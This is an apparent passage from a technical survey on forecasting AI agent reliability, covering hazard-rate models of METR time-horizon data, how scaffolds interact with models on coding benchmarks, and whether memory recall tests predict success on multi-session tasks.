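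In METR's tests, GPT-5 always solved some tasks and never solved others, which suggested that the tasks differed in difficulty. The repeated attempts in APIFlow-Bench show such differences clearly. No model passed more than 89% of attempts. If every task had been equally hard, even a model with that pass rate would have passed all five attempts on only 56% of tasks. The most consistent model did so on 86%, because its failures were mostly on the same tasks each time.

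Unequal tasks may also explain a puzzling forecast in Mittal's paper. It projects 42% success at eight steps and 24% at a hundred from an average step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61^8 is about 2% and 0.61^100 is practically zero. Mittal may have made a separate projection for each model and task and then averaged the results. In that case, the few combinations with near-perfect steps would account for almost all the success at a hundred steps.

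Mixing easy and hard tasks can also make an agent appear to become more reliable as it works, even though its chance of failing at each step stays the same on every task. In the example with 99% and 81%, 10% of runs fail at the first step. Only 3% of the runs that reach the eleventh step fail there, because most of them are on easy tasks. At the twenty-first step, the failure rate is 1.3%.

### Does the hazard rate fall during a task?

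This effect is at the centre of a dispute over METR's data. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his earlier hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted METR's results with the Weibull curve, which engineers use to model when machine parts fail:

chance of success = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*).

The number *s* sets the time scale, and *k* sets how the hazard changes during a task. When *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's original one. The hazard falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The estimate of *k* was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazards throughout a task, but *k* had hardly changed over the years.

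The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon and an enormous one far from it. For an agent with GPT-5's horizon, the two versions give these task lengths:

| | 99% success | 80% success | 50% success | 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | 2 minutes | 44 minutes | 2 h 17 min | 7.6 hours |
| Falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) | 7 seconds | 21 minutes | 2 h 17 min | 17 hours |

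METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and according to Ord it gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord calls these high-reliability horizons "deeply uncertain", which seems right. A company that needs 99% reliability can't get a usable estimate from a curve fitted mostly to tasks that agents sometimes fail.

A *k* below 1 doesn't by itself show that agents become less likely to fail the longer they work. Ord noted in a 2025 footnote that averaging tasks with different constant hazards produces a curve whose hazard seems to fall. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that if the slope of METR's curve is below 1, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce exactly the same curve whether the hazard within each task falls, stays constant or rises. More data of the same kind therefore can't distinguish these cases. Zhao also simulated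 tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, then fitted a single Weibull curve to the results. The fit gave *k* = 0.53, close to the value that had persuaded Ord.

#### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once gives the missing information. Take the mixed tasks again, with ten steps each. The chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is 42%. The chance that one run survives 20 steps is also 42%, because two runs of ten steps contain as many chances to fail as one run of 20. This match holds for any mixture of tasks, as long as the hazard within each task is constant. Zhao's general formula is

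chance that two runs both succeed at length *t* = chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*.

If two runs both succeed more often than one run does at double the length, *k* is above 1 and the hazard rises.

Zhao applied this to METR's records of individual runs and found no sign of a falling hazard in any version of the main analysis. For the strongest models, the evidence leaned towards a rising hazard. The 95% interval excluded a constant or falling hazard for all five of these models in METR's older set of tasks, and for nine of ten in the newer set. This evidence is fragile, because the count in the newer set fell to zero of ten when Zhao dropped the tasks whose length was estimated rather than measured by timing people.

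The calculation also assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a complete one-hour task. METR's data aren't enough to check this, because each task has only one length and the data show only whether the agent finished.

#### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each answer feeds into the next calculation. Each 48-step problem began with the same 24 steps as its shorter version. The open model Qwen3-8B tried 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48.

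The difference also appeared in three more experiments. With gpt-oss-20b, a second open model, success on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the problem had 96 steps. In one experiment, among Qwen3-8B runs that were correct through step 18, 1.8% failed on steps 19 to 24 when those were the last steps, compared with 13.4% when more steps followed.

So step accuracy isn't a fixed property of a model, even when the steps are identical. The biggest single cause of the higher error rate was the longer list of numbers in the prompt, although it added only 144 tokens (word fragments) for Qwen3-8B. When Zhao gave that model the correct answer to step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, the error rate fell back to about its level on short problems.

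Agents don't always do better with less text. When Mittal shortened the history that models could see, success fell faster with length, presumably because the cut removed something they needed. Zhao tested small models without tools on a single kind of task, which is very different from agent work. Still, the results show that the assumption can fail, and a METR task that takes a person eight hours may well come with more files and longer instructions than one that takes ten minutes.

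Different records can therefore answer different questions:

| What the tester records | What it can show |
|---|---|
| One result per task, for tasks of many lengths | How average success falls with length |
| Several results for each task | How much tasks differ, and whether the hazard rises or falls if early steps are equally hard at every length |
| Whether each run is still correct at fixed points | Whether the hazard rises or falls within runs of that length |
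| The same, for one task at two lengths | Whether early steps get harder when the task is longer |

In Zhao's step records for the arithmetic, multiplying success rates overestimated how often Qwen3-8B stayed correct to the end. In the first experiment, the share of its 48-step runs that did so was 49.5 percentage points lower than predicted by squaring each problem's success rate over the first half. On at least some of the problems, errors accumulated faster in the second half.

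### What a forecaster has to measure

Take an agent that gets 95% of steps right in a component test, and a task with 30 steps. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the test score alone:

| Assumption | Forecast |
|---|---|
| All 30 steps count and nothing else changes | 21% |
| Only 20 of the steps affect the grade | 36% |
| Accuracy drops to 90% in the second half | 10% |
| Half the tasks have 99% accuracy and half 91% | 40% |
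| The agent repairs half of its outstanding errors at each step | 91% |

To narrow this range, a forecaster needs four things besides step accuracy. The first is the number of steps that can cause the task to fail, which depends as much on the grader as on the work. Wan and colleagues' chains nominally had 20 jobs but behaved more like chains of six.

The forecaster also needs step accuracy in realistic conditions, with the agent's own earlier edits in place and a prompt as long as the real one. ChainSWE's comparison of clean and inherited code is a good example of how to measure this. To get a repair rate, a tester can plant an error in the middle of a run and count how many steps the agent takes to fix it, if it ever does. The tester can measure the spread between tasks by repeating each task a few times. Many testers already repeat tasks, but they often publish only the average, without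 the spread that the forecaster needs.

All four measurements require running the agent for at least part of a task, so component tests alone are less likely to be enough to calculate a new system's success rate. Testers may not have to run every long task in full, though. They could estimate the four quantities on tasks of moderate length and use them to forecast success on longer ones, but it's uncertain how long a task can be before these forecasts become unreliable. In APIFlow-Bench, multiplying the success rates for single jobs gave the right average for chains of two jobs, 84%, although large errors for individual systems cancelled out. For chains of 20 jobs, the forecast was 33 percentage points too low.

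## Can the scaffold's contribution be separated from the model's?

APIFlow-Bench and PACE each used a single scaffold, so their results can't show how a model would do in a different one. But models are often moved between scaffolds, for example when a company puts a new model into its existing agent or buys a different agent to run the same model. Performance would be easy to forecast in both cases if each scaffold helped or hurt every model to the same degree.

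### The separable model

*Agent psychometrics* makes this assumption when it adds a scaffold's ability to a model's. What the assumption implies is easiest to see in log-odds. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* has odds of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and an 80% chance means odds of 4. The separable model is

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = model ability + scaffold effect − task difficulty.

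Adding to the log-odds is the same as multiplying the odds. A scaffold that doubles the odds raises a model's score from 50% to 67%, from 80% to 89%, or from 95% to 97%. It can therefore add 17 points to one model's score and two points to another's without contradicting the formula.

Suppose model A scores 50% in scaffold X and 67% in scaffold Y, and model B scores 80% in X. Moving to Y doubles A's odds of success, so if the formula holds, it should also double B's, raising B's score to 89%.

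The formula fails when a scaffold multiplies the odds by different amounts for different models, which statisticians call an interaction. The clearest sign is a reversal, where the same change of scaffold raises one model's score and lowers another's on the same tasks. A scaffold effect that was the same for every model could produce a reversal only by chance, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks.

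### Predicting unseen pairs

*Agent psychometrics* fits this formula to public results from four coding benchmarks. The researchers then tested the formula on agents whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, but never together.

The AUROC for these new pairs was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A version that had already seen the results scored 0.949 and 0.935, so there was little room to do better. Predicting from each task's average success rate alone scored 0.852 and 0.839.

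This is a good result for predicting which tasks an agent will solve, but a weak test of whether the two effects are additive. The simple baseline ignores the agent, so most of the improvement could come from knowing which model the agent uses. The paper also compared other rules on SWE-bench Verified. Adding the two abilities gave an AUROC of 0.939, and taking only the larger or only the smaller gave 0.937. AUROC therefore barely distinguishes these rules, though they describe very different ways for a scaffold to work.

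The data are also sparse, since 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once. If a scaffold has run with only one model, its estimated effect includes anything unusual about that pairing. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports the same weakness in leaderboard data generally, where few pairs of model and scaffold recur across benchmarks.

In another of the paper's experiments, more useful to a forecaster, the predicted abilities of 30 new pairs on SWE-bench Verified were off by an average of 0.79 on the log-odds scale. For a task the agent solves half the time, an error of that size means a forecast of 31% or 69%. Running the new pair on about ten random tasks gives an equally accurate estimate, so the separable forecast is a reasonable starting point, but a short test can replace it. The paper also warns that the formula may stop working as developers train more models alongside specialised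 scaffolds.

### Comparisons that find little difference

In February 2026, METR tested whether models perform much better in their developer's own coding product than in a tester's generic scaffold. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before it carries one out.

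METR bootstrapped the comparison by repeatedly resampling the results and recalculating the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so there was practically no evidence that either was better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, METR's scaffold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The token limit doesn't seem to explain the result for Claude Code. When METR raised it from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the preliminary time horizon barely changed. However, METR's adaptations of both products were somewhat rough, and it tested GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which might suit Codex better. Both products are also designed for people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help when there was no user to respond.

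In METR's comparison, the scaffold made little difference to Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. But the two models had no scaffold in common, so the comparison can't test whether the scaffold's contribution is separable from the model's. In some preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so the scaffold's effect may depend on the model.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (ICML 2026), Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in the same three scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, success rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also tended to fail in its own way, regardless of the model. For example, OpenCode runs tended to sit idle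 until they ran out of time.

Most comparisons of models and scaffolds run each combination only once, so they can't separate a scaffold's effect from the ordinary variation between runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. They also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold typically reversed the outcome of 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same scaffold with the same model. Changing the model reversed 26%.

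Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 445 tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between scaffolds, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than five points. They also show that a single run can mislead. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored nearly the same in all three scaffolds in the first run, but in the second it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode. That gap was statistically significant in the second run alone, but not when they combined the runs.

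### The CORE-Bench case

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) had tested Opus 4.5 in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. After the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code, the score rose from 42% to 78%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives results for three other Claude models too. The last column uses each of them to forecast the Opus 4.5 score with the separable model:

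| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Forecast for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | 34% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | 60% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | |

Moving from CORE-Agent to Claude Code lowers Opus 4.1's odds of success from 1.05 to 0.73, a factor of 0.70. If the same factor applied to Opus 4.5, its odds would fall from 0.73 in CORE-Agent to 0.51 in Claude Code, or a 34% chance of success, which is 44 points below its actual score.

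This evidence against the separable model is a little weaker than it looks. The benchmark has only 45 tasks, and the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard* lists one run for each of these results. The fall from 51% to 42% amounts to four tasks. HAL also ran Opus 4.1 with a larger reasoning budget, and none of those runs scored above 42%, so the 51% may have been due to luck. Averaging the effects for all three other models raises the forecast to about 50%. That is still 28 points too low, so chance in the Opus 4.1 results is unlikely to explain the whole error.

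HAL later raised its reported score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 78% to 95% because it had found faults in the grading, not because of the scaffold. It accepted answers that the automatic grader had rejected on eight tasks and removed one task that no agent could complete. The scores in the table all come from the original grading.

### A larger test of the formula

Four models in two scaffolds are a small sample. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on three sets of tasks. The most striking results come from 63 difficult command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4. Claude Opus 5 scored 57% in the scaffold OpenHands and 30% in a leaner one called PI, while GPT-6 Astra scored 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. Given the other three scores, the separable model predicts that GPT-6 Astra would score 24% in PI.

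That is an extreme example, but the full table allows a fairer test. Each score is left out in turn and predicted by fitting the separable model to the other 19 on the same benchmark. The alternative is to ignore differences between scaffolds and predict the AI model's average score in the other three. On TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, both methods miss by about four points on average. On Terminal-Bench 4, the separable model misses by about eight points and the simple average by about six.

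Estimating a scaffold effect barely improved the forecasts, even though scaffolds sometimes mattered a great deal, because they differed mainly in which models they suited. On Terminal-Bench 4, the four scaffolds' average scores across all five models ranged only from 28% to 35%. Some of the forecast errors also reflect chance, because each score comes from a single final run of each task.

Records of the runs suggest why some pairs of model and scaffold worked badly. PI's command line has no default time limit, so a command that never finishes can block the agent for the rest of the run. This happened in 34 runs across two of the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most commands, so it had less need of a default. OpenHands stops a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 was repeating an edit request with a required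 part missing.

Kimi K3 scored highest in the scaffold openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 6 to 11 points. For the other four models, the best scaffold changed from one benchmark to another. The interaction between a model and a scaffold can therefore be stable enough to forecast, but only after someone has tested that pair.

### Why the results disagree

#### Training with a particular scaffold

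HAL suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code. If that were the main reason for the jump on CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 would probably have done at least somewhat better with Claude Code on METR's tasks too, but it didn't. Developers' own scaffolds aren't reliably the best for their models elsewhere either. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code was the best scaffold for Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, and Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra.

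The evidence for this explanation is stronger for smaller open models. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, compared models trained on records of successful agent runs with the base models they started from. SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B scored 53% in OpenHands, the scaffold that produced its training records, but 8% in OpenCode, where its base model scored 18%. OpenCode couldn't read the tool calls the trained model had learned to write, so most runs contained no usable action.

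Thangarajah and colleagues conclude more generally that this training makes models depend on one scaffold, because the trained models' scores vary more. They vary more partly because a model with a higher score has more points to lose. Changes in the odds of success show that training can make a model more dependent on one scaffold, but doesn't always. Moving from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent divided the odds by 3.9 for Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, a trained model, and by 2.1 for its base model. The same move divided the odds by 1.8 for SWE-Lego and by 4.7 for its base.

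Developers can also train a model to depend less on its scaffold. The report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits training on varied tools and formats for the model's steady results across scaffolds. Liu and Han found mostly steady results too. On their 445 tasks, averaged over two runs, the model's scores in the three scaffolds were within two points of one another. On the 45 hardest tasks, though, it scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

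#### Help that strong models don't need

HAL also suggests that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Starace (2026) made a broader prediction, that scaffolds matter less as models improve, before testing five models in three scaffolds for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. The scaffolds were ReAct; a team with a planner, an actor and a rater; and one that writes a plan before acting.

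On GAIA's easiest questions, the results for Claude models fit the prediction. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model was the most sensitive to the scaffold. Switching from ReAct to the team of three raised Opus 4.7's score from 56% to 84%. The same switch raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by about 6 points and GPT-5.5's by about 2, neither clearly more than chance. Starace found a highly significant interaction between model and scaffold in log-odds, so differences in the models' starting scores can't explain why some gained more than others.

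The size of the effect is less certain. A software fault spoiled many of the Claude runs, which the Claude figures exclude. Counting those runs as failures shrinks the gap for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions from 28 points to 14. ReAct also had a web browser, while the other scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the comparison mixes the effect of the tools with that of the loop.

*ClawsBench* (2026) found that the gains from two additions to a scaffold for office work can overlap. One addition raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate by 47 points and the other raised it by 54, but together they raised it by only about 50. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the gains came close to adding up. The paper suggests that the stronger model had reached the limit of what it could do on these tasks. Adding the two separate gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro would predict a success rate of about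 100%, but the agent with both additions succeeded little more than half the time.

#### Different kinds of task

A scaffold can help on some tasks and hurt on others, leaving the average score almost unchanged. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's scaffold and in deepagents, a neutral scaffold, on 80 private coding tasks. The overall scores were 49% and 50%. Anthropic's scaffold scored 9 points lower on repairs and changes to existing software, and 24 points higher on programming-contest problems. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern.

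Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and there were only 19 contest problems, so another study would need to confirm the result. But *Safety Under Scaffolding* found something similar on safety tests. Differences in scaffold effects between benchmarks explained about three times as much variation as the average scaffold effect. The separable model has no term for these differences, because it assumes that a scaffold helps equally with every kind of task.

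#### Tight budgets

A scaffold that trims the conversation well helps more when the context window is small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave agents a context window of only 20,480 tokens and eight minutes per task. Shortening old tool results and stepping in when the agent got stuck raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same change, with no further adjustment, also helped three models of different designs. So a large scaffold effect doesn't have to be an interaction between scaffold and model, because better use of limited space can help every model that runs short of it.

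A scaffold can also make a model perform worse if its budget is too small. In one experiment in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), models wrote better code without a scaffold than with one that allowed only ten steps. Running out of steps seems to have caused most of the problem, since results were much better with a limit of 75.

#### A poor scaffold to start from

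A scaffold can seem excellent because it is being compared with a broken one. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73% with a complete one. A forecaster who saw only those two scores might have thought they came from very different scaffolds.

This probably helps explain the CORE-Bench results. Three of the four models did better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, while METR found that Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in a simple loop. The comparison suggests that CORE-Agent was holding the model back, though it isn't conclusive because the two studies used different tasks. HAL built CORE-Agent to compare models in the same scaffold, which works only if the scaffold holds every model back equally.

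Even widely used scaffolds can have a fault that affects only some models. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on Liu and Han's 445 tasks. OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue when a response hits the length limit, a fault that wouldn't show up in tests of a model that writes shorter responses. Thirty-four of Qwen's OpenCode runs ended at the limit, and all but one failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, though the improvement could have been chance.

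### When a forecast can ignore the scaffold

A forecaster can usually ignore the scaffold when a model moves between well-maintained, general-purpose scaffolds, the type of task stays the same, and an error of about five points is acceptable. Liu and Han's results support this for ordinary bug fixing. Ignoring the scaffold is also fairly safe when the models' scores are far apart. In all four of Li and colleagues' scaffolds, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored below 10% on Terminal-Bench 4 and GPT-6 Astra scored at least 49%.

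Assuming that the scaffold's contribution is separate from the model's is unsafe when two models are close. Opus 5 led GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in OpenHands and trailed it by 30 in PI, so a test in one scaffold would have picked the wrong model for the other. The assumption is also unsafe when the score could fall on either side of a threshold, when the context window or number of steps is tight, or when a model learned to act from records of a single scaffold. In these cases, an estimate based on the assumption is a poor substitute for a test because it leaves out the interaction between model and scaffold.

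Forecasts of cost should almost always account for the scaffold. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success, while the costs for Claude Opus 5.5 differed by less than 10%. The scaffold with the shortest instructions and tool descriptions isn't always the cheapest. Those in mini-SWE-agent take up 800 tokens, compared with 16,600 in Claude Code. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more tokens in mini-SWE-agent, where it needed 141 steps per task, than in Claude Code, where it needed 104.

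A short trial in the new scaffold can catch the worst failures, but it can't measure small differences. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. Detecting a five-point difference four times out of five takes about 445 tasks. A short trial is therefore more useful for checking how runs end than for comparing scores. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure how often a run ends normally and produces an answer the grader can assess, right or wrong. A few dozen runs are enough to notice that a scaffold can't read a model's tool calls or keeps cutting its responses short. Either problem can ruin a forecast based on an accurate test of the model.

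## Do memory and tool-use scores carry over to whole tasks?

Developers also use component tests to compare memory systems by how well they recall old conversations, and models by how well they write tool calls. How well these scores predict performance on whole tasks depends largely on how much of the work of remembering or using a tool the tests include.

### The stages of using a memory

Suppose an agent fixed the `kernS` bug last week and discovered that an unrelated SymPy test always fails on its computer. This week it has a new bug to fix. To benefit from the discovery, it has to get through several stages:

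| Stage | In the SymPy job | Does a recall test cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to write | Make a note that the test always fails here | Yes, but from a ready-made conversation |
| Storing it | Keep the note until this week | Yes |
| Noticing the need for it | See the test fail and think of looking for a note | No, the question prompts the search |
| Retrieving it | Find the note among hundreds | Yes |
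| Acting on it | Leave the test alone and carry on with the new bug | No, a correct answer is enough |
| Replacing it | Delete the note once someone repairs the test | Some do |

The best-known recall tests are LoCoMo and LongMemEval. Both consist of questions about long conversations that run over many sessions (Mishra and Mishra, 2026, *When Does Memory Help?*). LongMemEval also tests whether a system gives the latest version of a fact that has changed.

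A system answering a typical recall question, such as "What is the user's budget?" from *Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), is given what to look for. But an agent that has to book a trip must realise for itself that the user once mentioned a budget.

Shen and colleagues wrote 400 requests that leave out details from earlier conversations, such as "book that flight". The agent is given the right tool and has to fill in the tool's arguments from memory. With the best ordinary search method, the F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrong values, was about 31 out of 100. When the researchers supplied exactly the right memories, it rose to 54. Better retrieval would therefore help a lot, but the models, from the older Qwen2.5 family, often got the arguments wrong even when given the right memories.

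### MemoryArena

*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) introduced MemoryArena, the most ambitious test of memory in whole tasks. It has 701 tasks, each a chain of subtasks, averaging about seven per task. The agent does each subtask in a separate session, so it can use what it learned earlier only if its memory supplies it.

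In the shopping tasks, the agent buys six products that have to fit together, so it needs, for example, the size of the television to choose the stand. In the travel tasks, people join a trip one at a time, with requests such as having dinner with Rebecca on the second day. The search tasks add conditions to a question one at a time. In the maths and physics tasks, the agent works through the intermediate results of a research paper.

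He and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini several kinds of memory. The simplest puts the whole history in the prompt. Five memory systems, including Mem0 and Letta, extract or condense information as the agent works. Four retrieval systems search a store of past work, for example by keyword or with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. These are the shares of tasks that the agent completed with some of them:

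| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Search | Maths | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 1% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 50% | 16% |
| Mem0 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 18% | 25% | 13% |
| Letta | 0% | 0% | 16% | 11% | 45% | 14% |
| Keyword search | 0% | 0% | 28% | 18% | 40% | 17% |
| Embedding search | 0% | 0% | 23% | 25% | 50% | 20% |

Separate memory clearly helped with the search tasks, where the record of one subtask can exceed 120,000 tokens, but it hurt performance on the shopping tasks. The agent bought the right product 58% of the time with the whole history in the prompt, but 41% of the time on average with the five memory systems. Those systems were also slower, taking 99 to 133 seconds per subtask, compared with 74 for the whole history. The pattern was much the same with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. One retrieval system raised its success on search tasks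 from 6% to 35%, but it got no more than 4% of the shopping tasks right with any of the four memory and retrieval systems tested, compared with 13% with the whole history.

The MemoryArena paper contrasts scores on its linked tasks with the near-perfect results that memory systems get on LoCoMo, a test of recall. A high recall score evidently doesn't guarantee success on linked tasks. But the main results don't compare each system's recall score with its MemoryArena score, so they can't show whether systems that recall more also make better agents.

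Forgetting also explains only some of the failures. In one experiment, He and colleagues put the correct results of earlier subtasks into the prompt, along with short summaries of how to do the work. Success on maths rose from 26% to 42%, but the other gains were 5 points or less, leaving shopping at about 3%, travel at 5% and search at 11%. An agent with a nearly perfect memory would still fail most of these tasks because it also has to reason about what it remembers, so a memory test alone could not have predicted those failures.

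Long chains of dependent decisions seem to cause much of the difficulty. In the travel tasks, with the whole history in the prompt, the agent met 48% of the requests at the start of a chain but only 15% of those four links along. In shopping, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right product 79% of the time. At that rate, six independent choices would all be right 24% of the time, but only 12% of the six-product sets were completely right. Later purchases are probably harder because they have to fit the earlier ones.

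Even MemoryArena doesn't test whether an agent notices when it needs a memory, because the scaffold in its experiments retrieved memories automatically at the start of each subtask.

### The same benchmark, six months later

*MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) compared four memory systems using the same model, tasks and scoring. It included all the shopping, maths and physics tasks, but only 30 travel and 20 search tasks.

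| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Search | Maths | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryLake | 0/150 | 0/30 | 4/20 | 9/40 | 12/20 | 20.5% |
| Whole history in the prompt | 1/150 | 0/30 | 2/20 | 5/40 | 9/20 | 13.6% |
| Embedding search | 0/150 | 0/30 | 2/20 | 7/40 | 8/20 | 13.5% |
| Mem0 | 0/150 | 0/30 | 3/20 | 8/40 | 6/20 | 13.0% |

All the researchers work for MemoryLake, whose product came first, though they are candid about how weak the evidence is. MemoryLake beat the runner-up by one task in maths, one in search and three in physics. When they ran the 20 search tasks twice with different output limits, it solved four in one run and three in the other. In travel, it met 43% of the added requests, compared with 53% when using the whole history.

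In the original study, embedding search scored four points higher on average than using the whole history, but here the two tied. Since two runs of the same benchmark differed on whether one memory method was better, a recall test's failure to predict the order is only weak evidence against the test. Finding out whether it can predict the order would require much larger samples.

Zhan and colleagues also found a failure in saving to memory. After each search subtask, the scaffold sent the agent's full record to memory, typically about 58,000 tokens and sometimes more than 200,000. Mem0 rejects anything over 100,000 tokens. Each rejection crashed the task, so Mem0 never reached the final question and scored 0 out of 20. When the researchers cut each record to about 30% of its text, Mem0 solved three tasks. A recall test based on ordinary conversations would be unlikely to reveal this problem.

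### Having a fact and using it

Mishra and Mishra built a benchmark called MERIT to test the later stages. In one kind of task, a customer-support agent agrees on a partial refund in one session, changes the amount in another, and has to pay it in a later session, when the amount appears only in its memory. Agents without memory almost never succeeded at tasks like this. With memory, they succeeded on between 55% and 100% of tasks that needed one unchanged fact.

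Tasks that relied on changed facts were harder for agents with some kinds of memory. Across three models and three types of work, agents with embedding search succeeded on 30% to 95% of these tasks. The search returned the old and new amounts together, with nothing to show which was newer. Agents did better with a summary that a model rewrote after every session (80% to 100%) or a list of facts in which new values replaced old ones (70% to 100%).

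In a pilot with GPT-4.1-mini, embedding search retrieved the latest value in 55 sessions, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. There were probably 60 sessions with embedding search, because the success rates come in steps of 5%. If so, retrieval succeeded about 92% of the time and the whole task about 50%, so a forecast based on retrieval alone would have been more than 40 points too high.

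Combining two memory methods that each work well can also make an agent perform worse. Mishra and Mishra added embedding search to the list of facts, and in the pilot the agent did worse than with the list alone on changed facts in all three types of work. The search brought back the outdated values that the list had removed.

The cheapest memory wasn't always the least reliable. On simple support tasks, putting every earlier conversation in the prompt cost 2.7 times as much per session as using no memory, while the list of facts cost about 1.4 times as much. But the quality of the list depended heavily on how the developers built it. When a language model replaced hand-written rules for extracting facts, success on IT tasks that needed several facts fell from 100% to 40%.

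A strong model can also recall a fact without acting on it. Claude Opus 4.8 had all the earlier conversations in its prompt but paid the changed refund in only 75% of cases, while three weaker models did so every time. It quoted the correct amount, then requested a supervisor's approval because the only evidence for the new amount was its own messages repeating the customer's claim. That may well be good judgement, but it means that a model's caution can matter as much to a forecaster as what the model remembers.

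### Reminders from a second model

An agent that doesn't notice when it needs a memory could get help from another model. In *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second model watches the agent and keeps notes. After each step it either sends the agent a short reminder or stays silent. Claude Opus 4.6 played this role in the main experiments:

| Agent | Test | Without reminders | With reminders |
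|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | τ²-Bench | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | τ²-Bench | 66.2% | 68.7% |

The reminders helped the weaker agent more. Opus 4.6 gained two of 85 tasks on Terminal-Bench, which could easily be chance, and none on τ²-Bench's airline tasks. The reminders also require an extra call to a leading model at every step. On τ²-Bench, Opus working alone beat Sonnet with reminders from Opus, so a developer who can afford the reminders may do better to use the stronger model as the agent.

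It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from memory. When Wu and colleagues removed the notes but let Opus keep giving advice, Sonnet scored 60.8% on τ²-Bench, compared with 61.2% for the full system in the same experiment, a difference of about one task out of 278. The notes seemed to matter more on airline tasks, where advice without them lowered the score from 68% to 62%. Even with notes, reminders from a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, slightly lowered another agent's results on command-line tasks until Wu and colleagues trained the smaller model for the job.

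### The stages of using a tool

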